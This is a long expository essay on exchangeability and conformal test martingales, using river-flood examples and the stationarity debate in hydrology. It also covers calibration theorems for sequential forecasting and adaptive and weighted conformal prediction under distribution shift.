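*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews tests for results that arrive one at a time and reports that all known tests of this kind use *conformal martingales*. A martingale is the running capital of a gambler who makes only fair bets. In a *conformal test martingale*, the gambler starts with 1 euro, never borrows, and bets on how unusual each new result will be compared with the earlier ones. These bets are fair if the results are exchangeable, so a large profit is evidence against exchangeability.

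For example, the gambler can bet on the river's ten yearly peaks. In year n, the gambler ranks the new level among the n levels so far, counting from the highest. If the levels are exchangeable, each rank is equally probable. Let p be (rank − ½)/n, which is close to 0 for an unusually high level and close to 1 for an unusually low one. (The standard version picks p at random between (rank − 1)/n and rank/n, which has the same average.) *WATCH* (2025), which applies the method to AI systems in use, multiplies the capital each time by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε sets the direction and size of the bet. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, so the gambler profits from high levels. In the fifth year the possible factors are 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 1, so the bet is fair.

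| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level (cm) | 314 | 284 | 311 | 300 | 341 | 297 | 317 | 305 | 340 | 301 |
| Rank so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Capital (euros) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.94 |

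The resident who believes that silt raises the river by 2 centimetres a year would want to bet this way, and would have 94 cents left after ten years. If every year had set a new record, the resident's capital would have reached about 19.50 euros in the tenth year and passed 100 euros in the fifteenth.

If the levels are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 euros is at most 1/100. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. Every bet is fair, so the expected capital at any later date is still 1 euro. If the probability of having reached 100 were above 1/100, those cases alone would contribute more than 1 euro to the expected capital, and the other cases couldn't reduce it because the capital is never negative. The bound holds however long the series is, so the gambler can check the capital every year without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1/100.

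*Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that if the gambler uses all the information in the data, the only bets that are fair under exchangeability never win or lose anything. A bet on next year's flood would have to be fair both for someone who gives a flood an independent probability of 0.1 every year and for someone who gives it 0.9. No bet that can win or lose is fair for both. But both consider the ranks of the levels equally probable, so the gambler bets on ranks instead of on the floods themselves.

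In 2003 Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman tried the method on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a collection that researchers already knew was uneven. Their program bet on how odd each digit would look beside the earlier ones. One betting scheme multiplied its capital by more than 10¹⁸, which has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁸ under any exchangeable opinion. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which Vovk wrote with five colleagues, uses similar bets to decide when a prediction program needs retraining. Shuffling guarantees exchangeability, so shuffled data serve as a control, and all the paper's schemes lose capital on them.

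A gambler who bets on change during a long stable period may lose nearly everything before any change occurs. Someone left with a tenth of a cent must multiply it by 100,000 to reach 100 euros. One remedy in Vovk's review, CUSUM, measures the gain since the capital was at its lowest. It limits how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever having one.

### Alarms and missed changes

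De Finetti regarded exchangeability as someone's judgement rather than a property of the process, so an alarm can't prove it false. But an alarm does show that something has happened that was improbable under every exchangeable opinion. The critic is therefore right that a record can count against a judgement of stability, and that people can agree on this even when their opinions about the frequency are very different.

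They may still disagree about what to believe instead. The trend test discredits only one of the four forecasts for the sixth block, the 0.40 of the person who thought that order made no difference. It does not discredit the other three, which range from 0.23 to 0.70, because a shop, a wearing tool and a machine with a new tool could each have produced the same test result.

The absence of an alarm is good evidence of stability only if the test would probably have detected a change. Suppose the town looks for a rise by comparing the number of floods in the two halves of a century. For a permutation test to raise an alarm at the 5 per cent level, the record must contain at least five floods, all in the second half, or at least eight, all but one in the second half. Someone who treats the years as independent, with a flood probability of 0.01 in each of the first fifty and 0.03 in each of the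 next fifty, would give such a record a probability of only about 1 per cent. The test would therefore almost certainly miss a tripling of the risk. Hydrologists often test yearly peak levels instead, which contain more information than a list of floods, but a century provides only a hundred of these peaks.

Even a test that detected every past change could not detect one that has yet to begin. If a dam opens upstream next week, the levels recorded over the last hundred years will stay the same, and so will the gambler's capital based on them. The town can base a forecast on the lack of an alarm only if it judges that next year will be like the years it has tested.

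### Long memory and trends

An alarm can also come from a process that is stationary, and in that sense isn't changing. If each day is either wet or dry and matches the previous day with probability 0.8, wet and dry days come in runs, and the frequency of rain over a long period varies about twice as much as it would if the days were independent. A tester who compares the two halves of a long record, using a permutation test set for a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, will get an alarm about a third of the time. The tester is right to reject exchangeability, because each day's weather depends on the previous day's, but would be wrong to conclude that the climate has changed.

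A tester who knows about this kind of memory can allow for it, since the influence of any one day fades within a week or two. In a process with *long memory*, the influence fades so slowly that whole decades can be wet or dry. The British hydrologist Harold Edwin Hurst found this in records of the Nile. Hydrologists describe it with the *Hurst exponent*, H, which is 0.5 for independent years and closer to 1 for longer memory. If single years have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n years has a standard deviation of σnᴴ⁻¹. For a century of independent years this is 0.10σ, but with H = 0.8 it is about 0.40σ, which makes the century's average only about as precise as the average of six independent years.

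If a process has long memory, a century of observations can easily include a rise lasting several decades that looks like a trend. In *On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools*, Koutsoyiannis (2008) complains that geophysicists often reject stationarity using tests that assume the years are independent, although they have good reason to think otherwise. His more basic objection is that stationarity is a property of the mathematical process used to model the observations, not of the observations themselves, and that it depends on what the modeler knows about the state of the system.

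This view, from an engineer interested in rivers, is very close to de Finetti's. The two people who agreed on a five-block cycle had the same record, but only the one who didn't know where the cycle began had a stationary opinion.

### The dispute over flood risk

Engineers call a flood with a yearly probability of 0.01 a "hundred-year flood". If that probability stays the same and the years are independent, the probability of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. If the yearly probability rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.03 over the 30 years, the probability of at least one is about 45 per cent. A bank that lends money for 30 years on a riverside house therefore needs to know whether to expect a rise.

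Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argue in *Stationarity is dead*, published in *Science*, that planners should stop assuming stationarity, the idea that natural systems vary within an unchanging envelope. They say that engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems on that assumption. According to a summary from a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration laboratory, Milly and colleagues considered the assumption out of step with climate science, at a time when the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure.

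Part of the opposition concerned the meaning of "non-stationary". Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, point out that a stationary process also describes a system that changes over time, so the term doesn't just mean "changing". They propose that modellers use it only when they can predict the change deterministically. For past changes with a known cause, such as new building in the catchment, they prefer to adjust the old observations to the new conditions and then use a stationary model.

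Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested the practical value of non-stationary models by reworking three published American examples: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the original estimates and examined how the choice of model affected the results. They concluded that one site's record is not enough to justify a non-stationary model. A fitted trend has to hold for the whole life of the planned structure, so the modeller needs to identify a well-defined mechanism behind it. Without one, the choice of trend adds uncertainty and can easily lead to physically inconsistent results. In such cases, they recommend keeping a stationary model that allows for long memory. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that longer records show local trends almost everywhere, but that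 these trends tend to reverse.

These critics make a strong case about the evidence. The resident's ten yearly peaks were compatible with both a steady rise and no rise, and the reason for expecting a rise came from knowledge of silt. Milly and colleagues can accept this, because their argument relies on a mechanism, climate warming.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's rule seems too strict, though. A person may think the flood risk will probably rise without being able to predict by how much. Suppose a resident gives a probability of 1/2 to a constant yearly risk of 0.01, and 1/2 to a steady rise from 0.01 to 0.03 over 30 years. The resident's probability of a flood is 0.01 for the first year and 0.02 for the thirtieth, so the opinion is non-stationary, although it contains no deterministic prediction. The probability of at least one flood in the 30 years is 36 per cent, the average of 26 per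 cent if the risk is constant and 45 per cent if it rises.

Someone with a stationary opinion need not forecast the old frequency either. After an unusually wet decade, a person who believes in long memory will expect the next few years to be wetter than average. Over that short period, the forecast may hardly differ from that of someone who believes in a trend. The two will differ more about the end of a 30-year loan, when the first person expects a return towards the average and the second expects the worst floods yet.

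### Official practice in 2026

Official rainfall estimates in the United States are moving away from stationarity. Many engineering standards and floodplain regulations cite NOAA's Atlas 14, the current national standard for how often heavy rain occurs. Its volume for Idaho, Montana and Wyoming, published in 2024, still assumes stationarity. Atlas 15, which will replace Atlas 14, will be the first to account for trends over time. A notice from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, gave 2025 as the date for preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states, but by May 2026 NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* gave September as the expected date. Atlas 14 remains the standard until NOAA publishes the final version of Atlas 15.

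Volume 1 of Atlas 15 estimates present risks from past observations, including their trends. Volume 2 projects those risks forward by multiplying Volume 1's estimates by factors from climate models. Serinaldi and Kilsby's argument suggests that Volume 2 matters more for a bridge meant to last 50 years, because it includes a reason for the trend to continue. However, its projections depend on the models being right.

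Politics nearly stopped Volume 2. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of it in spring 2025, according to *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*, a Washington Post report by Kaplan (2025) reprinted in the Daily Herald. Jeremy Porter of First Street, a nonprofit that studies climate risk, told the Post that without projections the estimates in Volume 1 would soon be out of date. Within days of the Post's report, ABC 17 News reported that NOAA had permission to continue with both volumes through the 2026 fiscal year.

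In its questions for reviewers, NOAA lists projections for levels of global warming from 1.5°C to 5°C and asks whether scenarios for future emissions would also help. In de Finetti's terms, these projections are conditional probabilities. To get the probability of a certain rainfall in 2060, an engineer must also assign a probability to each level of warming by then, which rainfall records don't provide.

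*Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, a review for the British government, found that estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges all assumed stationarity, with average sea level the one exception. A companion report, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*, called for a practical non-stationary method that could also cover rivers without gauges. Such rivers have no records, so anyone using the method would have to rely on data from other rivers and judge which ones are similar.

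### Changing an opinion after a surprise

Suppose a person judges a series of trials exchangeable, with a uniform mixing distribution, and then sees 50 failures followed by 50 successes. By the rule of succession, their probability of success on the next trial is 51/102, or 0.5. Most people would give up exchangeability at this point, but updating by Bayes's theorem never leads the person to do so. The probability of any future results, given the record, is the joint probability of the record and those results, divided by the probability of the record. Under exchangeability, the joint probability depends only on the total number of successes in a given number of trials, so reordering the future results doesn't change their probability, and the person's opinion about the remaining trials stays exchangeable whatever the record.

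That opinion also gives the person no reason to be surprised. There are about 10²⁹ ways to arrange 50 successes among 100 trials, and the person considered them all equally improbable. The actual arrangement stands out only to someone who had an alternative in mind, however vaguely.

A person can prepare for surprises by giving some weight, even a tiny one, to alternatives in advance, as with the mixture that included strict alternation. Suppose the person had given one part in a billion to a jump after the fiftieth trial, with unrelated success rates before and after it. The record has a probability of 1 in 2,601 with the jump and about 1 in 10³¹ without it, so the jump now gets nearly all the weight, and the forecast rises to 51/52, or 0.98. This solution is the closest to de Finetti's own account, since the person still learns only by conditioning. But the person must have thought of the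 alternative beforehand, and nobody can list every way in which a river might change.

Another option is to form a new opinion when the surprise comes. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the ordinary betting argument does not forbid this, because coherence only links the prices a person names at one time. The rule that people must later adopt their conditional prices is a separate assumption, and Hacking found no justification for it in the subjectivist writings of the time.

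David Lewis's betting argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973, was an attempt to provide one. This is the same argument that showed how the bettor on Pólya's urn could be led into a sure loss. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later stressed that no opponent can use it against someone who has no rule for changing their opinions, because there is no plan to bet against. A resident who reconsiders everything after a flood that nobody had imagined is therefore not incoherent before or after the flood.

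The argument still has some use as a warning against hindsight. Any record of 20 tosses fits one of about a million patterns exactly, so a person who looks for a pattern afterwards will always find one. Anyone who then treats those tosses as evidence for the pattern has used the same data twice. A partial safeguard is to ask what weight the pattern would have deserved before the tosses. Strict alternation would have deserved much more than most other patterns, but people are bad at judging what they would have thought before they knew the result.

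Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend a third option that many statisticians already use, which is to fit a Bayesian model, check it against the data and revise it if it fails. For the record with a single jump, a statistician could simulate many records from the fitted exchangeable model. The simulated records would typically switch between success and failure about 50 times, and seldom fewer than 35, whereas the real record switches once. Gelman and Shalizi argue that checking and revising models falls outside Bayesian confirmation theory, which holds that learning consists of updating probabilities, and that this theory has discouraged some statisticians from checking their models at all. They think good Bayesian practice is closer to proposing a hypothesis and trying to refute it.

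Model checking lets a statistician notice a failure without having fully described an alternative, though the statistician still has to choose what to check. As with a permutation test, a failed check does not determine what should replace the model. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman himself considers this philosophy underdeveloped. De Finetti could again reply that the model only approximated a more complicated opinion. That seems true of most models, but it means that the calculations leave out part of what the statistician thinks.

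The town can combine these methods. It can give weight in advance to changes it has reason to expect, such as the effects of logging, a dam or a warmer climate, and run a test for those it has not thought of. If the test gives an alarm, the town will have to judge what has changed, and only later floods can test that judgement independently. With one peak a year, that could take decades, and the town may have to decide about the flood wall long before then.

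## Forecasting guarantees that assume nothing about the process

Some forecasting methods need neither a test for change nor an opinion about what has changed. Mathematicians have proved that these methods keep to a stated error rate on every sequence of outcomes, even one designed by an opponent to make them fail. If such a guarantee could settle the probability of the next event, forecasters would not need to add a judgement to the record of past outcomes.

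### Calibration

The oldest of these guarantees concerns *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent forecast, on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent forecast, and so on. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that calibration resembles the frequency definition of probability but does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. The days with a 30 per cent forecast need have nothing else in common. Calibration is therefore attractive for a changing process, because nobody has to decide in advance which days to group together.

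### Certainty about one's own record

Dawid proved that coherent people must expect to be calibrated. Suppose that someone forecasts each day's weather the evening before, sees every outcome, and derives all the forecasts from one coherent opinion. A tester then picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew beforehand. The rule might pick every day, the days with a forecast near 30 per cent, or the days that follow rain. Let pₖ be the frequency of rain on the selected days up to day k, and πₖ the average forecast for them. If the selection never ends, the forecaster must give probability 1 to

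pₖ − πₖ → 0.

Betting explains why. If the forecaster bought a 1-euro ticket on rain at their own price on each selected day, they would consider every purchase fair. The gain on one ticket has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 euros, so the average gain on n tickets has one of at most 0.5/√n. This average gain is exactly the gap between the frequency and the average forecast. After 10,000 selected days its standard deviation is at most 0.005. (Dawid's proof that the gap vanishes in the limit uses countable additivity.)

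Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that people who see each outcome before making their next forecast always expect to be calibrated, while those without this feedback expect to be only under a further condition. The bent coin, for example, has a probability of heads of either 0.3 or 0.7. Someone who has to forecast every toss in advance will say 0.5 each time, knowing that the eventual frequency will be different. With feedback, their forecasts will move towards 0.3 or 0.7.

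The theorem is awkward because it applies to every coherent opinion, however foolish. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day is equally likely to exceed or not. After 100 days, the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's figure 80 times. The forecaster originally gave 80 or more such days a probability of about 1 in 1.8 billion, yet must still consider the next figure equally likely to be too high or too low. They can't raise it because the earlier figures were usually too low, since it is already supposed to take account of everything they know, including those 80 days. Dawid concluded that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent.

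He found this hard to accept because realistic forecasters know that they may be badly calibrated. Under what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, people should not give probability zero to anything they think could happen. Dawid advised people to treat their own opinions like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify when it fails. He admitted that modifying an opinion does not guarantee better forecasts.

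The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem assumes a superhuman forecaster. To have the opinion it describes, a person would need to anticipate every future observation and discovery and say how each would affect the forecasts. Such a person would already have decided how to respond to 80 misses in 100, so the misses would give them no reason to change anything. This defends the theorem well and fits de Finetti's view that learning never corrects an opinion. But actual forecasters have never worked out such an opinion, so Dawid's advice still seems sensible for them.

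*The calibration question* (1984) rejects the limiting-frequency standard as irrelevant to the probability of any event, much as de Finetti rejected limits. It proposes treating calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and proves that every coherent body of opinion is calibrated in this sense. Calibration of this kind therefore can't help anyone choose between two coherent forecasters.

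### A sequence that defeats the forecaster

Dawid doubted that any coherent opinion would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would be. Suppose that whenever the forecaster states a probability x, it rains with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. The frequency of rain then differs from the forecast for every value of x. For example, it rains on 60 per cent of the days with a 10 per cent forecast and on 30 per cent of those with a 70 per cent forecast.

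Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simpler construction, which he credits to Oakes and Dawid. An opponent who controls the weather makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half. Against someone who uses the rule of succession, the series begins like this, with 1 for snow:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
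| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The opponent's rule has produced a series that alternates between snow and no snow. It always snows when the forecast is below one half and never when it equals one half, although all the forecasts approach 0.5. A forecaster who noticed the alternation would do much better on this series, but the opponent's rule would produce a different series against that forecaster. Belot also reports a 1985 result by Mark Schervish that a single sequence can defeat every computable forecasting method.

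Belot argues that such failures are typical. Suppose two players take turns extending a series of outcomes, each adding as many as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can follow the opponent's rule on every turn for long enough to push the forecaster's average error above 0.25, either on the days with forecasts below one half or on the rest. The sequences on which the forecaster stays calibrated are therefore topologically "meagre", or negligible. Belot concludes that coherent forecasters are certain they will succeed at a task they typically fail.

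His conclusion depends on a strict notion of "typical". The second player could just as easily add long runs of snowy days and then longer runs of dry ones, so sequences in which the frequency of snow settles to any limit are negligible in the same sense. Few people would conclude from this that the frequency of heads in coin tosses will never settle. The theorem proves that no method succeeds on every sequence, but not that a good forecaster is likely to fail on real weather.

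### Forecasts that include a coin toss

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who may randomise can become calibrated on any sequence. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.51 as the probability of snow, and an opponent has to settle the weather before the toss. The opponent cannot make it snow only on the 0.49 days. Whatever they do, snow will in the long run be about equally frequent on both kinds of day. If it snows half the time, each forecast is wrong by only 0.01. If it snows more often, the forecaster moves to a higher pair of numbers.

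Randomising the forecast works only if the toss stays secret until the outcome is settled. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. A published forecast of a bank run, unlike a forecast of rain, may cause or prevent the event. If people respond to the announced number, the outcome can depend on the toss, and the proof no longer applies.

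Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, outline a proof by Sergiu Hart that also gives the size of the error. For each forecast value p, they take the trials with that forecast and find the absolute difference between the number of successes and p times the number of trials. The error is the sum of these differences. Suppose at first that the forecaster knows the opponent's probability for each outcome and announces it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Over T trials, rounding adds at most about T/N to the error. Chance variation in the outcomes adds about √(T/N) for each of the N values, or √(NT) in all. These two amounts are equal when N is the cube root of T, and the total error is then roughly T^(2/3).

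In reality the forecaster doesn't know those probabilities. But the minimax theorem of game theory implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, one randomised strategy does well against all of them. Over a million trials, the total error is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors, or an average of 0.01 per trial.

The exponent stayed at 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit figure below 2/3, about 0.6629, which reduces the 10,000 errors in a million trials to roughly 9,500. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a computationally efficient method with an exponent below 2/3. It also reports that no method can get the exponent below 0.54389, or about 1,800 errors in a million trials.

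These figures treat 0.49 and 0.51 as unrelated forecasts. *Smooth* calibration treats nearby forecasts as almost the same, and forecasters can achieve it without randomising. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (November 2026) proved that an opponent can force any forecaster into a smooth error of order √T over T trials, or about 1,000 for a million trials. This matches the best existing guarantee and so settles the rate.

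Foster and Vohra's theorem does not contradict Oakes's, because their forecaster chooses numbers partly at random instead of reporting an opinion. Someone who announces a 0.51 probability of snow instead of 0.49 because a coin landed heads has not come to believe that snow is more likely, so de Finetti would have called the announced number a move in a game.

### Calibration without foresight

Many forecasters can be calibrated on the same series while disagreeing about every event in it. In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart consider a place where it rains on alternate days. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on every rainy day and 0 per cent on every dry day, while another gives 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average quadratic penalty of 0 and the second 0.25.

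Foster and Hart split this penalty into a calibration score and a *refinement* score, which measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. A third forecaster who says 80 per cent on the wet days and 20 per cent on the dry ones has poor calibration but perfect refinement, and a penalty of only 0.04. Since anyone can make the calibration score as small as they like, Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the whole penalty. They also give a simple way to calibrate an expert's forecasts without losing the expertise, which is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain so far on days when the expert made the same forecast.

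Rewarding calibration alone can encourage people to misstate their opinions. Suppose it rained on 55 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance of rain. If the forecaster then announces 50 per cent on ten days they know will be dry, the record becomes 55 in 110, which is perfect calibration. Yet each false forecast adds 0.25 to the quadratic penalty, while an honest forecast of zero would add nothing. *Truthfulness of calibration measures* shows that the common measures of calibration have this fault to varying degrees, and proposes one under which honest forecasting is close to the best strategy.

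The constant forecast of 50 per cent fails a stricter test, such as one that checks only the odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of those days or on none. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strong enough criterion of this sort must come to agree in the long run. He proposed treating the agreed values as objective probabilities, relative to the information the forecasters use.

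This is the most serious challenge in the calibration literature to the claim that a record does not determine the next forecast. It does not refute that claim for any actual record, because the agreement holds only in the long run. A forecaster can replace the next forecast with any number between 0 and 1 and then return to the approved method. In Dai and Fishelson's measure, that changes the average error over T trials by at most 2/T, or 0.0002 after 10,000 trials. Every long-run guarantee still holds after the replacement.

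### Sets that adjust after each miss

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of values, such as a range for next year's highest river level, instead of a probability. Suppose we know the sizes of the errors in a model's last 19 yearly predictions. If someone judges them exchangeable with the size of next year's error, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the probability that it will be no larger than the 18th smallest old error is 18/20. Adding that old error to next year's prediction and subtracting it from the prediction gives a range that will contain the river's peak with a probability of 90 per cent.

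Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by adjusting the sets as results arrive. Let α be the desired share of misses, here 0.1, and let αₜ be the share that the method aims for at time t. Let errₜ be 1 if the outcome falls outside the set and 0 if it falls inside. The update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a step size that the forecaster chooses. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes undo one miss.

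The proof takes only a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every possible value, so it can't miss and αₜ must rise again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, which brings αₜ down. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that αₜ has moved in total by γ times the difference between the desired and the actual number of misses. Since αₜ can't move far, that difference can't be large:

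|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the share of misses could be anywhere from 0 to 28.1 per cent. After 10,000, it must be between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent. The bound guarantees a share within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years of daily forecasts and 18,100 years of forecasting the river's yearly peak.

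A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets erratic. With γ = 0.05 the bound is 19/T, so 1,000 forecasts guarantee a miss rate within two percentage points of the target. But three misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next set contains every possible river level.

The method did well in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, which used γ = 0.005. They forecast the volatility of share prices and compared the adaptive sets with fixed sets that always aimed for 90 per cent coverage. The fixed sets failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed near their target. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 shares and chose to show four on which the fixed method clearly failed. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. Only the fixed sets missed far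 too often whenever a new time zone began to report.

Gibbs and Candès's results depended on how they measured error. Dividing each error by the volatility the model had predicted worked well, but with raw errors, coverage varied much more. They explain that coverage depends on how close the measured errors are to being stationary. The long-run guarantee doesn't require stationarity, but to perform well from year to year, the forecaster has to find a measure that makes the errors close to stationary.

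### Everything or nothing

A forecaster can meet a 90 per cent target without using any data about the river. For nine years in a row they predict only that the peak will have some height, and in the tenth they give an empty set, which contains no heights at all. They are right in exactly nine years out of ten, whatever the river does, but their forecasts give no information about the peak. The adaptive method is far more sensible, but its guarantee depends on the same two extreme sets. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) note in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that methods of this family sometimes produce infinite or empty sets in practice.

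No method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage of the next outcome with an informative set when the data are arbitrary, because the next outcome may have nothing to do with the earlier ones. For the same reason, the past record supporting a forecast cannot guarantee that it will succeed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) calls such a one-step coverage guarantee impossible. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive method's guarantee, which concerns average coverage over the whole stream, as weaker.

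Much work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make the average guarantee more useful. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* limits the average width of the intervals as well as the misses, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) treats small intervals as a second objective. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) looks for algorithms that keep to the target within separate groups, such as a town's winter and summer forecasts. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) examines whether the guarantees still hold when a forecaster reports sets only at selected times.

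Liu and colleagues remove the need to choose a step size. They treat the problem as dividing money between two imaginary shares, one that pays well when a set misses the outcome and one that pays well when the set covers it, and apply a known investment algorithm. In their experiments, this method balanced width and coverage better than the other methods they tested. Their bound does make a mild assumption about the process, which is that the model's errors grow no faster than some power of time.

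### Giving old data less weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, offer a guarantee for the next outcome itself, at the price of a quantity that nobody can observe. Their method gives each past trial i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually lower for older trials. They prove that the probability of covering the next outcome falls short of the target by at most

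Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here Z is the whole series, including the next trial, and Zⁱ is the same series with trial i and the next trial swapped. The unknown quantity d is the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under Z and its probability under Zⁱ. If the series is exchangeable, swapping doesn't change these probabilities, so d is 0 and the guarantee is not weakened.

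Suppose that the trials are independent, that the distribution of outcomes shifts by a distance of at most ε with every trial, and that each trial has ρ times the weight of the one after it. For a long record, the bound is then 2ερ/(1 − ρ). The table gives the maximum possible loss, in percentage points, for a 90 per cent guarantee.

| ρ | Drift of 0.001 per trial | Drift of 0.005 per trial |
|---|---|---|
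| 0.95 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 99 |

The range will contain the next outcome with a probability of at least 86.2 per cent with ρ = 0.95 and the slower drift, but the guarantee is worthless with ρ = 0.99 and the faster drift. Lowering ρ to 0.9 or below leaves the old trials with too little weight to support a 90 per cent range, so the method returns every possible value.

The distance d depends on the distribution of the next outcome, which the record doesn't contain, and a new dam could bring d close to 1 for every past year. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that people who use the method implicitly assume that the weighted sum is small. They recommend it when someone knows something about how the data are likely to change, and add that rough knowledge is usually enough. In their example of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal sets fell far below 90 per cent coverage for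 a long stretch, while the weighted sets stayed close to it. Giving recent data more weight was a judgement that suited electricity demand but would not suit a series that repeats an old cycle.

### Decisions that an average can support

Defenders of these methods can reply that people often need only good results on average. Suppose a builder can pay 100 euros to cover a site for the day, and rain on an uncovered site does 500 euros of damage. Covering is worthwhile if the probability of rain is above 0.2. On days with a calibrated 30 per cent forecast, leaving the site open costs 150 euros on average, so the builder is right to cover it. Over many days, whether or not the climate is changing, a builder who uses calibrated forecasts as given will do at least as well as one who adjusts them by a fixed rule, such as treating every 30 per cent as 10 per cent.

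Foster and Vohra found a similar benefit in repeated games. If all the players make calibrated forecasts of one another's moves and respond to those forecasts as well as they can, their play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which no player would gain by departing from their assigned moves.

The reply is convincing for decisions that recur often, have similar stakes each time and soon reveal their outcomes. Examples are an electricity supplier buying reserve power every day, a bakery ordering flour and an insurer with thousands of small policies. They can tolerate individual misses because the gains and losses add up over many decisions. But even they need more than calibration. If it rains on alternate days, a constant forecast of 50 per cent is calibrated, yet the builder who uses it covers the site every day and spends 100 euros a day, while one with perfect foresight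 spends an average of 50 euros a day.

An average is a poor guide when a few cases matter much more than the rest. A method that covers the river's level on 900 of 1,000 days can meet its guarantee even if the 100 misses include every day on which the river overflowed. The town could still use such a method to decide each morning whether to close the riverside road, since it would have 1,000 results in under three years and a needless closure does little harm. But the flood wall is a single decision whose consequences last for decades, so the town needs a probability of floods during those particular decades.

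## Whether the added assumptions are opinions or facts

To get a probability of floods over the life of the wall, the town must add an assumption to its record, such as that the years are exchangeable or that silt raises the river by 2 centimetres a year. De Finetti regarded the resulting probability as an opinion. An objectivist can agree that frequencies are not enough and still hold that the added assumption is a claim about the river, which is true or false whatever the residents believe.

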